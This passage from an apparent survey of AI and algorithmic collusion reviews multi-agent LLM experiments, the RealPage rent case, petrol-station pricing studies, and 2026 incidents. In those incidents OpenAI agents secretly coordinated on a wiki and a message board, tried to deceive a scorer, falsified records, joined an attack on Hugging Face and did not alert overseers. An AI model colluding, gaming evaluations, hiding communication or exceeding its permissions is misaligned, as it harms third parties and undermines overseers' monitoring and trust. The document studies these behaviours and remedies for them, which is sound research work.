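| Liar's Bar, hint | 11.9 | 21.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Cleanup, hint | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |

Neither game clearly shows both a gain for the allies and a loss for the other players. In Liar's Bar, the allies with the channel tripled their score, but the other players scored no less than before. Part of the gain may come from a rule that awards 2 points for leaving an honest claim unchallenged. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the other players lost because they scored 3.9 in separate runs without any tool. However, the other players were already scoring less than 3.9 before the channel opened.

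In Cleanup, the other players lost almost everything and the allies gained little or nothing. The allies froze players about as often as before, so they probably stopped freezing each other and kept the other two frozen instead. In the runs with the channel, those two had done most of the cleaning. Freezing them may have kept apples from growing, which would explain why the allies gained so little.

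### Private talk within a team

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel without suggesting a use for it, whereas an offer to help one player beat the others suggests what the tool is for. In one of their three settings, agents divide up software jobs, and each knows its own skills and free hours. The team earns points for completing jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points if two agents pick the same job. The other two settings are a group of hospitals and a set of meetings to schedule.

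These tasks have a known scoring formula, so Nakamura and colleagues could calculate the best joint result and measure harm to the team as the shortfall from it. They also calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair with the private channel has a coalition advantage if it has less regret than its teammates. Separately, a language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

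Nakamura and colleagues tested nineteen models with and without the private channel. Adding the channel raised the average collusion rating by 0.51, a small but statistically clear increase. The average coalition advantage rose by 0.31, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no detectable effect on what the pairs did. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance.

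One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a significant gain for the pair when Nakamura and colleagues ran it 50 times. They had picked it for the longer test because its first result was high, and they treat the finding as exploratory.

The higher ratings are also ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues give as an example of unprompted collusion a message in which an agent claims a job, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. This is ordinary teamwork, except that the rest of the team could not read the message. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra communication from the effect of secrecy.

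### Why plans did not become actions

By default, every agent was instructed to improve the team's result, so the pair had little reason to work against its teammates. When the two agents were instead instructed to maximize their own joint reward, the collusion rating rose by at least 1 point for 15 of the 19 models, and the coalition advantage also rose for 15. Some pairs planned to collude but failed to profit, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

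One explanation is that other agents took the best jobs first. To test it, Nakamura and colleagues let a pair of Kimi K2 agents choose before everyone else. The pair still gained no significant advantage and did not take the better choices available to them.

In one experiment, colluders tried to steer teammates toward worse jobs by presenting those jobs as good for the teammate, claiming authority, or offering favors. But the colluders sometimes hindered each other by then choosing the same attractive job, which incurred the penalty for duplicates. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that persuasion generally helped the colluders, but in their averages, it reduced the pair's regret in only 13 of 27 combinations of model, tactic and communication network.

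In other cases, the colluders lacked the power to carry out their plan. In the hospital setting, two departments that tried to favor themselves often did badly because they controlled little beyond their own schedules. Pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies did much better. When such a pair sought its own gain, its team fell no further short of the best result than teams without colluders did. A company that watched only the team's total result could therefore miss a coalition that had shifted rewards toward itself.

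Reading the agents' messages has limits too, because researchers have shown that language models can hide messages in ordinary text.

### A rule the agents could not follow

Cahyono studied agents that check each other's work, using a game that Shi and others designed. In each episode, two agents each test a different piece of Python code and record whether it has a bug. They exchange short messages about their tests, and each then accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. Because the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and a message can hold only 200, agents that follow this rule have to reject everything.

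The reward gives agents an incentive to break the rule. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is correct, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on the agent's work is correct. When both have done their work properly, each earns 20 points if both accept and nothing if both reject. Accepting then earns an agent more regardless of what its partner does, so the two do not need a threat or an agreement to keep accepting. Most pairs came to accept each other's work without an explicit agreement, though some Gemini and DeepSeek pairs made one. One Gemini agent proposed that they accept "if our conclusions seem reasonable".

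Cahyono considered collusion established once both agents had accepted in two episodes. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the records of 15 such pairs, then restarted each pair from that point several times with one thing changed, so the comparison does not depend on how readily a pair had begun to collude. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
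|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, not explained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward ends | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward ends | 0% | 0% | 0% |

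Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted together, so the reward was necessary to start the behavior. The behavior continued after rewards ended, even when a notice at the start of every episode said that rewards were no longer paid and that the rule still applied. GPT-6-Luna pairs accepted less often after the notice, but the drop was too inconsistent across pairs to be statistically clear.

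The 10-point penalty for each acceptance without the log only canceled the 10 points an agent earned by correctly accepting good work. If both agents had done their work properly, mutual acceptance still earned each of them 10 points, while mutual rejection earned them nothing. The result therefore does not show that these agents ignore penalties. A larger penalty, or a deposit that an agent forfeits when caught, might have worked better. The audit message, which said that the acceptance had broken the rule, had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna and a much smaller one on the other two models.

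### Replacing a partner or removing memories

When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy and stopped the reward, the new agent never accepted. The remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. If the agents had accepted each other's work mainly in return for being accepted, the remaining agent should have stopped when its new partner kept rejecting its work. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often than they had with their old partners, so the partner's behavior had some influence.

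If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well. Within five episodes, collusion had returned in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs in which both agents were fresh. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 for fresh pairs. Fresh DeepSeek pairs colluded so quickly that there was no difference to measure. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

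These figures don't show that the old agent taught the new one to collude. A pair colludes when both agents accept, so if one already accepts, only the other still has to. Gemini was the only model whose newcomers accepted clearly more often than agents in fresh pairs.

Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every pair, but deleting only part of their memories usually did not. The agents remembered their chats, the reasons they had given for each verdict, and private reflections on why they had earned a reward. Deleting the chats ended collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents and reduced it to 45% for Gemini, but had no effect on DeepSeek. Deleting only the reflections made little difference for any model.

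In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents remembered only their last five episodes. Both agents accepted in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward ended and in none of the next five, by which time they had forgotten every rewarded episode. Pairs with full memories stayed at 72% throughout. For this model, remembering the reward seems to have sustained the behavior.

### Whether accepting was a reasonable adaptation

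Cahyono concedes that accepting a summary is a reasonable response to an impossible rule. Rejecting everything would have made the checks useless, and the agents had no way to ask anyone to fix the channel. The game also marked an agent's verdict as wrong when it rejected good work. Cahyono therefore treats the agents' initial acceptance of summaries as an adaptation, and their continued acceptance after the reward ended as the problem.

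But persistence could also be part of the adaptation. The agents had learned from the feedback that summaries were acceptable in practice, and the notice about pay did not contradict this. One DeepSeek agent apparently thought that accepting was the protocol, since it wrote after the notice, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

The test with a repaired channel supports this reading. Cahyono planted faults in one agent's work and told agents that they could now send complete logs. Colluding GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek agents each accepted none of 45 faulty pieces, and Gemini agents accepted 2 of 45. Their earlier leniency had not made them careless when they could see the evidence. However, the test does not show whether an agent would have insisted on the log if its partner had withheld it.

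GPT-6-Luna agents rarely protected each other in other ways either. When an auditor asked agents whether their partner's full log had arrived, all 60 answers were truthful, even though the partner lost 10 points if the agent admitted that it had not. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favor, agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

The agents' response to the audit message is the best evidence against the charitable reading. After being told that they had broken the rule, DeepSeek and Gemini pairs still accepted together in more than 80% of episodes. They could no longer have interpreted the rule as allowing summaries, though the only way to follow it was still to reject everything.

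The results are good evidence that a learned exception to a rule can outlast the reward that produced it, but weaker evidence that the agents were acting for each other's benefit. Whether the exception persists may also depend on the task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs answered questions from a database instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had ended reduced mutual acceptance to 1 episode in 25.

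### Who lacked the information and who lost

The three designs create different information gaps and give agents different reasons to collude:

| Study | Who lacked information | Who was harmed | Source of the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Rudzicz | The two players outside the alliance | Those players, clearly only in Cleanup | Points in a competitive game, plus a tool that the researchers supplied |
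| Nakamura and colleagues | Teammates who could not read the private channel | Nobody measurably on average, unless a prompt set the pair against the team | None at first, then an instruction |
| Cahyono | An operator who sees only the verdicts, and each agent, which lacks the other's log | The operator, who loses its check | A reward that conflicts with the rule |

Competition gave agents in Liar's Bar and Cleanup a natural incentive to pursue points, even without a secret tool. But competitors in a real market rarely receive an offer of a ready-made alliance. The acceptance rates therefore show how models respond to such an offer, and are weak evidence of how often they would look for a partner themselves.

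Cahyono's incentive was built into the game, but it may be the most realistic of the three, because companies do write rules that nobody can follow and then reward people for finishing the work anyway. The harm is harder to judge, because the main measure counts acceptances without the log, and accepting sound work that way does the operator little harm until something goes wrong.

Cahyono's agents knew that the check had never happened, which the operator might not have known. Unlike Tirole's supervisor, the agents had no evidence to hide. An operator could discover the missing check by comparing the length of the logs with how much the channel could carry, without rewarding either agent for informing on the other.

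## Field evidence: pricing software and agents at work

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the information each agent had and its payoffs. In the field, companies choose these for their own reasons, so researchers must infer the effects from market prices or from records kept for other purposes.

### What RealPage could see

A landlord can look up the rents that nearby buildings advertise, but not the rents their tenants agreed to pay, which may be lower because of a free month or another discount. These discounts correspond to Stigler's secret price cuts, and RealPage could see them. According to the complaint that federal prosecutors filed in August 2024, competing landlords gave RealPage nonpublic data on their rents and lease terms. RealPage used the pooled data both to train its software and to calculate a recommended rent for each apartment. The landlords did not see each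 other's records but received recommendations based on them, while tenants had neither the data nor the recommendations.

Prosecutors said this enabled landlords to compete less and raise rents, ProPublica reported. They also alleged that the software had features that limited rent decreases and aligned competitors' prices, and that RealPage hosted meetings at which competing managers shared sensitive information, according to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*. The suit relied on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade, and Section 2, which forbids monopolization, according to *United States*, a briefing on the case by the law firm Baker McKenzie. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

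The allegations combine several possible causes of high rents. A feature that resists rent cuts could keep rents up even if the software used no data from rivals, and managers who meet in person can collude without software.

The case ended in a proposed settlement in November 2025, so the court never held a trial on whether the software had raised rents. Newsday reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, and that the deal needed a judge's approval. The settlement left lawsuits by state attorneys general and a class action in Tennessee unresolved, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*.

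National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the settlement bars RealPage's software from using competitors' nonpublic data when calculating rents. RealPage may still train its models on nonpublic data that is at least 12 months old, but the models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company must accept a court-appointed monitor and may not discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on nonpublic data, in its meetings about the software.

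The 12-month delay might not prevent collusion by itself. In the earlier example, each seller earns 10 a month from colluding, 12 from undercutting and 6 from competing. Even if a rival learns of a cut only after a year and then competes forever, undercutting pays only if a seller values income a year from now at less than a third of income today, and few landlords are that impatient. The ban on using the data to calculate rents and the limit on local estimates probably matter more, because a model that cannot distinguish between neighborhoods is little help in finding which landlord cut rents.

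These rules cover nonpublic data, so RealPage can still forecast demand from public sources. In the theory of an informed intermediary, the outcome depends on how much of such a forecast the intermediary reveals. Simulations suggest that revealing less can raise or lower profits.

### Estimating the effect on rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated the effect of rent-setting software. They hand-collected management companies' adoption decisions and matched them with data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019.

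Within the same market, buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in busts than buildings without it. A landlord acting alone would do the same with a better forecasting tool, so this is not evidence of collusion. But rents in buildings with the software were also higher in markets where more buildings used it.

To find out whether coordination explains those higher rents, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants choose between apartments. They used these estimates to calculate the markup over cost that landlords would charge if each maximized only its own profit, and the markup they would charge if all users of the software maximized their joint profit. They then tested which assumption fits the data better.

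In an invented example, an apartment rents for $1,500. If its landlord acts alone, the model implies a markup of $300 and a cost of $1,200. Several neighboring buildings then adopt the software, and the rent rises to $1,530 although nothing else has changed. If the landlord still acts alone, the model implies that the cost has risen by $30. If the software's users act jointly, it implies that the markup has risen to $330 and the cost is still $1,200. A neighbor's choice of software should not make a building more expensive to run, so joint pricing is the better explanation.

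Their test favored coordination, which they estimated raised markups by about $25 a month per apartment. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers applied a similar model to more recent data and estimated an average cost of $70 a month for tenants in apartments that used pricing algorithms. Because the models are similar, the second estimate does not independently confirm the first.

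The main weakness is that nobody observed the landlords' costs. If the model's estimate of how readily tenants would move to another building is wrong, its estimate of the markup is wrong too, and the error could look like coordination. Companies also chose when to adopt the software, and might have done so while renovating their buildings or in cities where they expected rents to rise. Comparing buildings within a market reduces this problem but doesn't account for differences between companies.

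The study cannot separate the effect of pooled data from that of a shared algorithm either. Landlords who bought the same program might have moved their rents together even if each had given it only its own records. The settlement is based on a reasonable theory about the data, but the rent estimates do not show that removing the pooled data would remove the markup.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations offer a test of pricing software in a market where sellers already know each other's prices. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public authority almost immediately, and anyone can look up the prices on a phone. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published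 in 2024.

The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from three signs: how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted abruptly at about the same time.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when local competition changes. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by other stations of the same brand. If many of them adopted the software, the brand's head office had probably chosen or promoted it, and that decision is unlikely to depend on competition in one town.

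In the 2020 version, adoption raised margins by an average of 9% at stations with local competitors but did not raise them at stations without any. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did. The published version reports the same pattern for markets with three stations, where margins rose only once all three had adopted.

The strongest evidence that the software affected competition is that margins did not rise at stations without competitors. They should have risen there too if the software had only found more profitable prices, or if the brands had raised margins everywhere for some other reason. The timing also suggests an effect on competition, since margins in two-station markets started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues think this delay is consistent with algorithms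 that gradually learn to collude.

But a year is also long enough for managers to notice that a rival always matches their cuts and to change the software's settings themselves. Two stations that bought from the same supplier might have received similar programs or advice. Researchers cannot tell from price records which of these explanations is right, and nobody forced a station to cut its price to see whether its rival would retaliate.

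The method of identifying adopters could also distort the comparison. A station without the software may start changing its price more often because its rival has. Assad and colleagues could then have counted both stations as adopters when only one had bought the program. In some of the markets they classed as "both adopted", two managers may instead have been watching each other closely.

In *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022), Leon Musolff found that some Amazon sellers' programs regularly raised their prices to get rivals' programs to raise theirs too. This depended on rivals seeing the increase, as the German stations could. Neither case involved private information or required a company like RealPage to pool data. Rules on pooling data would therefore do little where sellers' actual prices are public.

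### Agents that shared answers on a wiki

Price data show outcomes but not the reasons for them. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 left a different kind of record, the messages the agents wrote to each other.

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four researchers published in September 2026, documents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on an old German-language programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

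The agents had to look up answers to questions, usually five, under time limits. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then only about a minute for each later question. During the break, it did not know what the later questions would be. Answers that other agents had already found were therefore valuable, especially in the later rounds.

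In late May the agents began posting lists of useful links. In mid-June they began messaging each other directly, asking for answers and pooling results. The researchers call this collusion because the agents cooperated to gain an advantage that their developers had not intended. The behavior also fits the definition used here, with OpenAI as the principal. The researchers could not tell whether the task was a test or part of training. If it was a test, shared answers would have made the agents look better at research than they were. If it was part of training, OpenAI would have rewarded them for copying.

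On June 21, visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI appeared on the wiki. The next day, the agents posted almost nothing, and the researchers conclude that OpenAI had probably found out and stepped in. The researchers could see the posts but not the agents' reasoning, so they have less evidence of why the agents cooperated than of what they shared.

A username is weak proof of who is posting, but OpenAI later confirmed its role. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so only after Reuters had published the story, and did not say when it had learned of the posts. OpenAI described the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and said that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within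 weeks*, the company said it was "past time" to define one and promised to publish a framework soon.

The first report was also incomplete. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports that within days independent researchers had identified at least 12 more websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who were still finding others.

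### A message board during a cybersecurity test

The other incident is better documented because outside investigators saw the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

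Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way; the evaluation's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were like this. Agents on the board quickly found how to produce the right flag without solving the task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they kept looking for a way to deceive the scorer.

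That search led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
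| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives were hard to separate.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, which checked only the flag. Those that had the right flag could have submitted it and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the attack did not improve their scores. The agents lacked information that their principal had, and their mistaken belief kept the collusion going without any real reward.

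### Cooperation without much enforcement

In the theory of repeated games, colluders need a threat of punishment to sustain cooperation. Wijk and colleagues found little sign of one on the board. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and did not seem to free-ride on the work of others. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

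That agent had little to lose, because it believed the scorer would reject it anyway. Others came under pressure. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment, another agent urged it to keep its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds. A sense of obligation may have helped keep the agents cooperating, as punishment does in the theory, although agents that write about obligation do not necessarily act on it.

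The board also let anyone post under any name, and on July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, which proved that the same agent had written them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. However, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

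More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew joined it, although many recognized that it was outside their task. OpenAI quotes some that refused. In the records that Wijk and colleagues searched, between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. A principal that relies on one agent to report another would have received no warning from these agents, though OpenAI had given them no obvious way to report and no reward for doing so.

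### What OpenAI knew and how it responded

An internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. The leaders' repairs happened to erase the existing board. New evaluation runs began on July 7, and agents were communicating again within a day. In Cahyono's experiment, wiping both agents' memories ended their collusion, but the reward had also ended. OpenAI's new agents still had the difficult tasks that had given earlier agents a reason to look for help.

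OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns: cheating to get a reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting each other's goals. It suspects that the communication began in training where agents were allowed to work together, then spread to tasks where this wasn't allowed. It found that unauthorized communication became more common during one training run.

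After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the main model involved and temporarily stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI improved the monitor using knowledge of this incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic for other incidents.

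OpenAI set the investigation's dates and could redact nonpublic information, although it agreed on the questions with the investigators. Nolan quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, who objected that such investigators depend on the company for future access. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had joined the attack. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents did this only in small tests. However, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records with the agents' raw reasoning. They traced a random sample of messages and concluded that the agents in these records were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many of the records had gaps, so the investigators believed they had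 a little over 90% of that activity.

### How often it happens, and why

Both incidents show that agents can start to collude at their principal's expense without anyone telling them to, but neither shows how often this happens. The 1,200 agents on the July board were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but that figure comes from one evaluation with unusually difficult tasks. The wiki was discovered because it kept a public edit history. Agents that used a private channel, or a site that deletes old pages, would have been harder to find.

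Companies also decide what to disclose. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the wiki, according to Nolan, but no American law required it to tell the public. The European rules may also leave gaps. According to The Next Web, the code of practice OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki used by agents does not clearly fit either category. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how willing companies are to report them.

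The causes are also hard to separate. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. These were 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. This strongly suggests that impossible tasks encouraged agents to collude. But an agent that cannot solve its task also works for longer, so it has more time to come across the board. OpenAI says the agents behind most of the activity had used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

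Training to cooperate, mistaken beliefs about the scorer and the absence of OpenAI's usual safeguards could also have contributed. To separate these possible causes, OpenAI could rerun the evaluation in a sealed copy of the system and change one condition at a time. It could give agents only solvable tasks but keep them working for just as long, or tell them exactly what the scorer checks.

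## Trials of remedies

Agents keep colluding only while they gain more from it than from leaving the group. Rewards for reporting other members and fines for colluding both make leaving relatively more attractive. An independent competitor can take the colluders' sales, and withholding information can keep them from noticing when one of them cheats. Researchers have tested rewards, fines and withheld information on language models, while the case for independent competitors rests mainly on proofs.

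### Paying an agent to betray its group

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a reporting scheme for robots and other agents that share a pool of tasks. Each agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins. An agent that has agreed to collude can report the plan before the group carries it out. If the report proves true, the reporter collects the other colluders' deposits.

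Suppose n agents collude, each deposit is D, and each colluder would complete m tasks at a profit of u per task. The first to report collects n − 1 deposits, so reporting pays if

(n − 1)D ≥ mu.

Liu and colleagues also add any cost that colluders save by leaving work undone.

In an invented example, ten agents share 1,000 tasks equally and earn 100 on each, so an honest agent earns 10,000. Two of them collude, take 20 extra tasks each and earn 12,000 each. Assuming that a colluder who reports the other collects its deposit but loses all other income, the deposit must be at least 12,000. With three colluders it could be 6,000, because the reporter would collect two deposits. If the reporter can go on working honestly, it loses only the extra 2,000, so with two colluders a deposit of 2,000 is enough. In the worst case, two colluders take all 1,000 tasks and earn 50,000 each, so the deposit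 must be at least 50,000 if the reporter loses all other income.

Liu and colleagues tested deposits of up to 4,000 in a simulation with ten agents and tasks that paid 100 each. Without a deposit, the agents always colluded. With the models' randomness set to zero, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 2,000. At the highest randomness setting, collusion fell close to zero in all three models tested only with a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000.

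These deposits are far below 50,000, so the worst-case condition cannot explain why they worked. The agents may have had much less to gain from colluding, or they may have reacted to the existence of a penalty without working out whether it was large enough. The second explanation is suggested by what happened when Liu and colleagues kept the deposit but removed the reward for reporting. DeepSeek's collusion rate rose again at high deposits and reached 53% at 4,000, although a larger penalty should never make collusion more attractive to an agent that calculates its profit.

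In another simulation, two colluders who physically blocked the others reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.5% to 62.3%, and the share returned to normal once one of them reported the plan. But the researchers had decided in advance who would collude and who would report. The runs show that the payments work as designed, but they did not test whether an agent would choose to report.

In a small physical test that involved more choice, two robot arms competed to collect blocks while a robot car moved around them. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its gains for blocking the other, and the car began to auction its help. With the scheme, the models controlling the robots said they would not collude, and several were ready to report others.

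### Side deposits and false reports

Colluders can counter a reward for reporting with a side contract, in which each pays a second deposit to the group and forfeits it by reporting. If this deposit is as large as the reward, it cancels the gain from reporting.

To prevent this, Liu and colleagues hide the reporter's identity with a ring signature, which proves that someone on a list signed a message without revealing who. An outsider given a list of ten agents has a one in ten chance of guessing the reporter. The other colluders can narrow it down further, because only members of their group knew about the plan. In a group of two, the accused agent knows who reported it. Anonymity therefore protects reporters best in large groups. Anonymity still affected the models' choices. When Liu and colleagues removed it, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%.

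An agent might also accuse honest agents to collect their deposits. To discourage this, a reporter has to stake an amount equal to its own deposit. Suppose it accuses n − 1 honest agents and the manager wrongly believes it with probability p. The accusation loses money on average if

p(n − 1)D < (1 − p)D,

which simplifies to p < 1/n. Falsely accusing one agent pays only if the manager is wrong more than half the time, but accusing four pays if the manager is wrong more than a fifth of the time. A larger deposit does not help, because it raises the reward and the stake equally.

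The manager checks a report by watching whether the accused do what it describes. The scheme was supposed to spare the manager from detecting collusion, which Liu and colleagues consider very hard with robots because a missed grasp may be deliberate or accidental. A report makes detection easier because the manager knows whom to watch, but the manager still has to recognize collusion. The accused could also abandon the plan, and an honest reporter would then lose its stake. Liu and colleagues reply that the colluders' side deposits would make backing out expensive, but this protects a reporter only if the group took such deposits.

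### Leniency for human cartels

Competition authorities also encourage cartel members to inform on each other, usually by offering immunity rather than payment. The first firm to confess escapes its fine, and later ones may get a reduction. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of European truck makers, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016 for a long-running cartel. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

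Immunity is valuable only to a firm that thinks it might be punished. If a firm sees a 10% chance that the authorities will uncover the cartel and fine it 100, immunity is worth 10 to it. If it earns more than that from the cartel, it will stay silent unless it fears that another member will confess first. A payment from the other colluders' deposits is worth the same no matter how unlikely detection is. Some American authorities similarly pay individual informants a share of the fines they collect, and the survey cites evidence that this substantially increases the number of good tips.

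The two approaches also differ in timing. MAN received immunity for a cartel that had already done harm, while the rule proposed by Liu and colleagues gives no reward once the damage has begun. This stops an agent from profiting first from the collusion and then from the report, but it also leaves colluders with no reward for exposing a scheme already under way.

A 2023 proposal by Banerjee, described in the survey, requires no report. A platform promises to top up the income of the first seller that abandons a high price, but only if the others retaliate by cutting their prices. In the earlier example, each seller earns 10 from colluding, 12 from undercutting and 6 under punishment. If the platform raises the 6 to 10, a seller that undercuts earns 12 once and 10 from then on, which is better than colluding at any discount factor. If every seller expects this, they compete from the start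 and the platform never has to pay. However, the platform must distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition. The survey also warns that agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards.

Any payment requires someone who can hold and transfer money. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) point out in *Position* that a commercial platform that already charges for computing or access can do this by adjusting its fees, but open-source and decentralized systems often have no central authority to do it.

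### Whether agents can report, and whether they want the reward

A human informant can hand over emails and testify, but an AI agent may offer only its own summary of what happened. That summary is soft information, so a platform would have to check it against system records. The Q-learners that settled on a high price because they had never learned that undercutting is profitable made no agreement, so they have none to report. Banerjee's rule could still apply to them because it depends only on prices.

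The reward must also matter to the agent. This is doubtful for language models, since Zhou and Ackerman, and Belotti and colleagues, found that promised rewards did not improve models' work. Rewards may still affect reporting, which is a choice rather than a matter of effort, and the agents in Liu and colleagues' simulation did change their choices as the deposit rose. But those agents were playing for money, and an agent with a different task might ignore a deposit that its owner had paid.

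An inducement to give way can even make models less likely to do so. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested language models that made estimates for a financial audit and then came under pressure to change them. The models gave way in 194 of 1,484 trials when the request came with a neutral sentence, but in only 52 when it came with a hint of a career benefit. A hint of a job from the client's chief financial officer also raised the rate at which models escalated the matter, by 97 percentage points in one model family and 63 in another. The models seem to have treated the offer as a threat to the auditor's independence.

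An agent that receives a bribe from another agent may report it without any reward, which is encouraging for a principal worried about such bribes. But a model might also treat a bounty for informing on another agent as improper, in which case the wording of the offer could matter as much as the amount.

### Fines from outside and a ban in the prompt

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban on collusion with a system of warnings and fines. They used a market from earlier work by Lin and others, in which two firms each decide how much to make of two products. One firm makes product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If the firms make Q units of a product in total, each unit sells for 100 − Q/2.

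In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If the firms divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price rises to 70, and each firm earns 1,800. Lin and others found that language models soon moved toward such a division without being told to collude.

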